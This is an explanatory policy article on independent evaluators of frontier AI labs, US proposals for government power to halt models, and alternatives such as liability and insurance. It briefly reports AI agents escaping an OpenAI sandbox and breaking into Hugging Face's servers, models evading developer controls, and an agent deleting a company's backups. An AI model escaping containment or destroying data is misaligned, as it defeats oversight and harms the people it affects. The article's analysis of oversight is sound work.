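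Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the third tier and has similar publication rights. It can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed, and Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents and practices.

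These terms followed a dispute. Until at least 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets and discussed with evaluators having company employees watch them work. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all its discussions, but confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports from firms it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports, but does redact confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

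A redaction right is reasonable for details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but those details can also matter for judging risk. For example, a list of what Mender can reach is both sensitive and the most important thing an assessor could publish. METR has the right to say when it disagrees with a redaction, so it can at least tell readers where to be suspicious.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. thezvi called the assessors credible partners with valuable investigations to do, but argued that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

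Embedded evaluators are funded in different ways. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria for independence also rule out holding equity in Anthropic. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its staff would still know that a harsh report could hurt a business partner.

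Security practitioners disagreed about how much six people can achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the METR arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and contrasted it with the much larger groups of examiners who work inside big banks. Krell is right that six people can't review everything, but they can still do a lot if, like tax inspectors, they choose what to examine without the company knowing in advance.

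Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded work is hard to repeat because outsiders can't redo interviews or inspections of private systems. A second evaluator with the same access could check a sample of the first one's findings, but Reuters reported that the companies have discussed barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make developers harder to compare.

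Both companies still choose who assesses them. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to soften criticism, even if the company isn't paying. A common fund that selected and paid evaluators would weaken that incentive, as long as developers couldn't turn away the evaluators the fund selected.

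## Should a government be able to stop a deployment?

A power to block would be most useful before a developer trains or tests a dangerous model inside its own company, because outsiders have no say at that stage and can't prepare. The two most detailed US proposals would let officials use that power only against an imminent catastrophe, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have met that standard.

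### Who wants what

The Trump administration prefers voluntary review. An earlier draft of its June executive order included a mandatory 90-day review and formal authority to evaluate models, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump rejected that draft on 21 May because it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The best argument for voluntary review, as for Britain's testing agreements, is that companies may share more with officials who can't veto their product.

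Others want the industry to regulate itself under government supervision. Their model is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms and is supervised by a federal agency. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let AI companies set up a similar organisation. Such an organisation could hire people at industry salaries and change standards without waiting for Congress.

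OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February, so he has an example close to hand. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed account, summarises his five principles:

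- Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model can't help build its successors for a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
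- An agency sets safety requirements for each level of capability and blocks models that lack them, even when no disaster is imminent.

Licensing goes one step further by requiring a developer to wait for approval, whereas ordinary rules let it proceed until a regulator objects. The argument for this is that the developer holds most of the evidence and should have to produce it. Amodei's last principle comes close to a licence for the most capable models. In June, alongside his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's.

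Some politicians want to go beyond licensing. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban "superintelligent" AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Refusal, error and internal use

| Position | If the developer refuses | If the assessor is wrong | Internal deployment |
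|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | No penalty under the order | A missed danger goes ahead; the developer can ignore a false alarm | Only if the developer offers the model |
| Supervised self-regulation | Depends on whether membership is compulsory | Companies have a reason to correct false alarms quickly, but less reason to look for missed dangers | Possible, if the members agree to it |
| Mandatory rules with emergency orders | Fines and possible prosecution | A missed danger goes ahead; a mistaken order halts a safe model | Yes, but only in an emergency |
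| Approval beforehand | The developer can't lawfully proceed | A mistaken approval reassures customers; a mistaken refusal delays a safe model | Only if approval comes before training or internal use |

The administration already stopped a deployment in June, when it used an export control order against Anthropic's most advanced models. The choice is therefore mostly between letting officials improvise a veto from export controls and giving them one with conditions, deadlines and an appeal written down in advance.

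The FRONTIER Act would put some of this into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, "including internally", according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. PolicyRisk lists civil penalties of up to $10 million for defying an order, as well as possible criminal liability. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be 0.2% of that revenue, so the threat of prosecution would probably matter more.

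The weakness of this power is that the Secretary can use it only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The thresholds are much the same as California's: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Few officials would have seen an imminent billion-dollar disaster in the alert that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June. By the time the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, they were moving so fast that an order would probably have come too late.

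A rule that applies before testing would have had a better chance of working. Under Amodei's last principle, an agency could require proof of containment before a developer runs a model with strong hacking ability and no safeguards. The proof would have to cover the indirect routes out of containment. OpenAI had validated its sandbox before July, and an assessor who accepted that validation would have approved the test.

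### Anthropic's own bill was weaker

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the bill used the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but only for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

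Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The judge would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

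The draft would also have overridden state laws such as California's. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the wording. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

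Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By 30 November he was much harsher. He liked the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed did none of what the essay describes. He expects the company to keep opposing strong laws, though he would be proved wrong if it publicly endorsed a bill with all five principles.

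Any such bill will probably have to wait for the new Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control the House, as Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) notes, so Obernolte will be in the minority.

### What bank examiners can do that AI evaluators can't

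Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank examiners have far more power. They can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and in extreme cases close it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports that she doesn't see the purpose of evaluators who can only investigate and report. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but said they can force a company to make an informed decision.

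Hill was responding to Amodei's September essay. In November, Amodei added a government power to block deployments, which answers much of her objection. The comparison with bank regulation is still weak in two ways. First, bank examiners check capital and cash against agreed ratios, and nobody has an equivalent ratio for how likely an agent is to leave its sandbox. Second, when a bank fails, regulators can sell its accounts to a healthy bank and insured depositors keep their money, but nobody can take back stolen credentials or a model that people have already downloaded.

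Hill also pointed out that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses. The power to close a company doesn't help if regulators don't foresee the problem.

### Delay and China

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, calls the FINRA idea a "DMV for AI", referring to the US offices that issue driving licences. He argues that the self-regulation is a cover for a government agency that would approve models before release, and that China would win while US companies waited (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Hot Air adds that Amodei's law would bind only American developers, and cites one index on which a Chinese model released in November scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra.

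Amodei replies that tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres would keep US companies far enough ahead to be careful. But he puts their lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead.

The effect of a delay depends on what it holds up. If officials review each model for 60 days before release while research continues, every model arrives two months late, but the delay doesn't grow. A 60-day wait before each model can help build the next one could add up. If each wait added its full length, a developer that needs six months per generation would complete three generations in two years instead of four. The real loss would be smaller, because staff can keep using the older model during the wait. Anthropic has begun with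 a 14-day delay.

So Sacks's objection is strongest against a queue with no deadline, and a statute could set a deadline. The objection is weaker against checks on internal tests. A developer can check a sandbox's connections in days, and OpenAI's failure to find the gap in its own sandbox contributed to a two-week pause in August.

### Who would do the checking

CAISSI, the agency Amodei suggests for the job, has a budget of $15 million. A June discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, according to ArcaMax. It would also have ended the agency's authority after three years, which would make it hard to recruit people who want a long-term career there.

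The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers to assess the largest developers. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that verifiers would compete, improve their methods and lose their licences if their work proved inadequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers this to writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date.

Competition among evaluators could also lower audit standards. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Licences and conflict-of-interest rules reduce that risk, but someone still has to define what a good audit is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in OpenAI's June proposal, which gave far more detail on how federal law would override state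 law than on how anyone would measure risk.

Even a competent assessor will block some safe models. Suppose 2 of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and the assessor catches 80% of those but wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones. On average, it will block 1.6 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so three-quarters of the blocked models will be safe. The share of dangerous models among those allowed still falls from 2% to about 0.4%. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm a dangerous model does and how quickly a developer can correct a mistake.

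### Secrecy, capture and false assurance

A regulator that blocks a model owes the developer its reasons, but those reasons may include details of how to carry out an attack. The regulator could show the evidence to a judge in private and publish only the order and a short summary. The public would still have to trust some decisions without seeing the evidence.

Officials could also abuse this power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who control the kill switch. The objection is serious, and the June suspension makes it less hypothetical. A reasonable compromise would let officials halt a model for a few days on their own authority, then require a judge to weigh the harm of keeping it halted against the harm of letting it resume.

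Le Pogam also thinks that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the rules, which would protect them from new competitors. Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. Hot Air objects that Anthropic's sample bill defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's largest models use. A higher threshold, combined with a revenue test like the FRONTIER Act's, would address most of this complaint, but it would also exempt small developers whose agents can do serious damage.

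Approval may make people less careful. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case review could let companies continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but worries that a company could easily game them. An approval that covers one stated use and expires when the agent's access changes would give less assurance than a general certificate. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with every rule.

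### What could work without a veto

| Tool | Before harm | Only afterwards | Developer's internal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Gives companies a reason to prevent harm | Compensates victims who can prove their case | Yes, if they harm an outsider |
| Insurance | The insurer can insist on controls or refuse cover | Pays claims up to a limit | Only if the policy covers them |
| Procurement conditions | An agency can demand tests and a list of permissions | The agency can end the contract | Only if the contract covers them |
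| Duties on deployers | The law can require narrow access, separate backups and a way to stop the agent | Fines and orders to fix faults | Yes, if the law treats the developer as a deployer |

Liability deters companies least from causing the largest harms. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year, and a company that had to pay for all of it would have good reason to spend heavily on prevention. If the company could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost falls to $10 million a year. Amodei and Zvi both want to keep liability but don't think it is enough alone.

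An insurer can ask for proof of working backups before it covers a company like PocketOS. But insurers base prices on past losses, and there have been few comparable incidents. A flaw in one popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, so insurers will probably cap or exclude coverage for the worst cases.

Governments can set procurement conditions without a new regulator, but these give them less leverage over a company that doesn't need their business. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and by December the company had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

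Duties on deployers would help most with ordinary agents, which no proposal for frontier models would cover. A rule against agents deleting backups would have saved PocketOS's data, whichever model it used. If the law also treated developers that run their own agents as deployers, the same duties would have applied to OpenAI's test environment in May, two months before the break-in. They would have applied without anyone having to predict a catastrophe.
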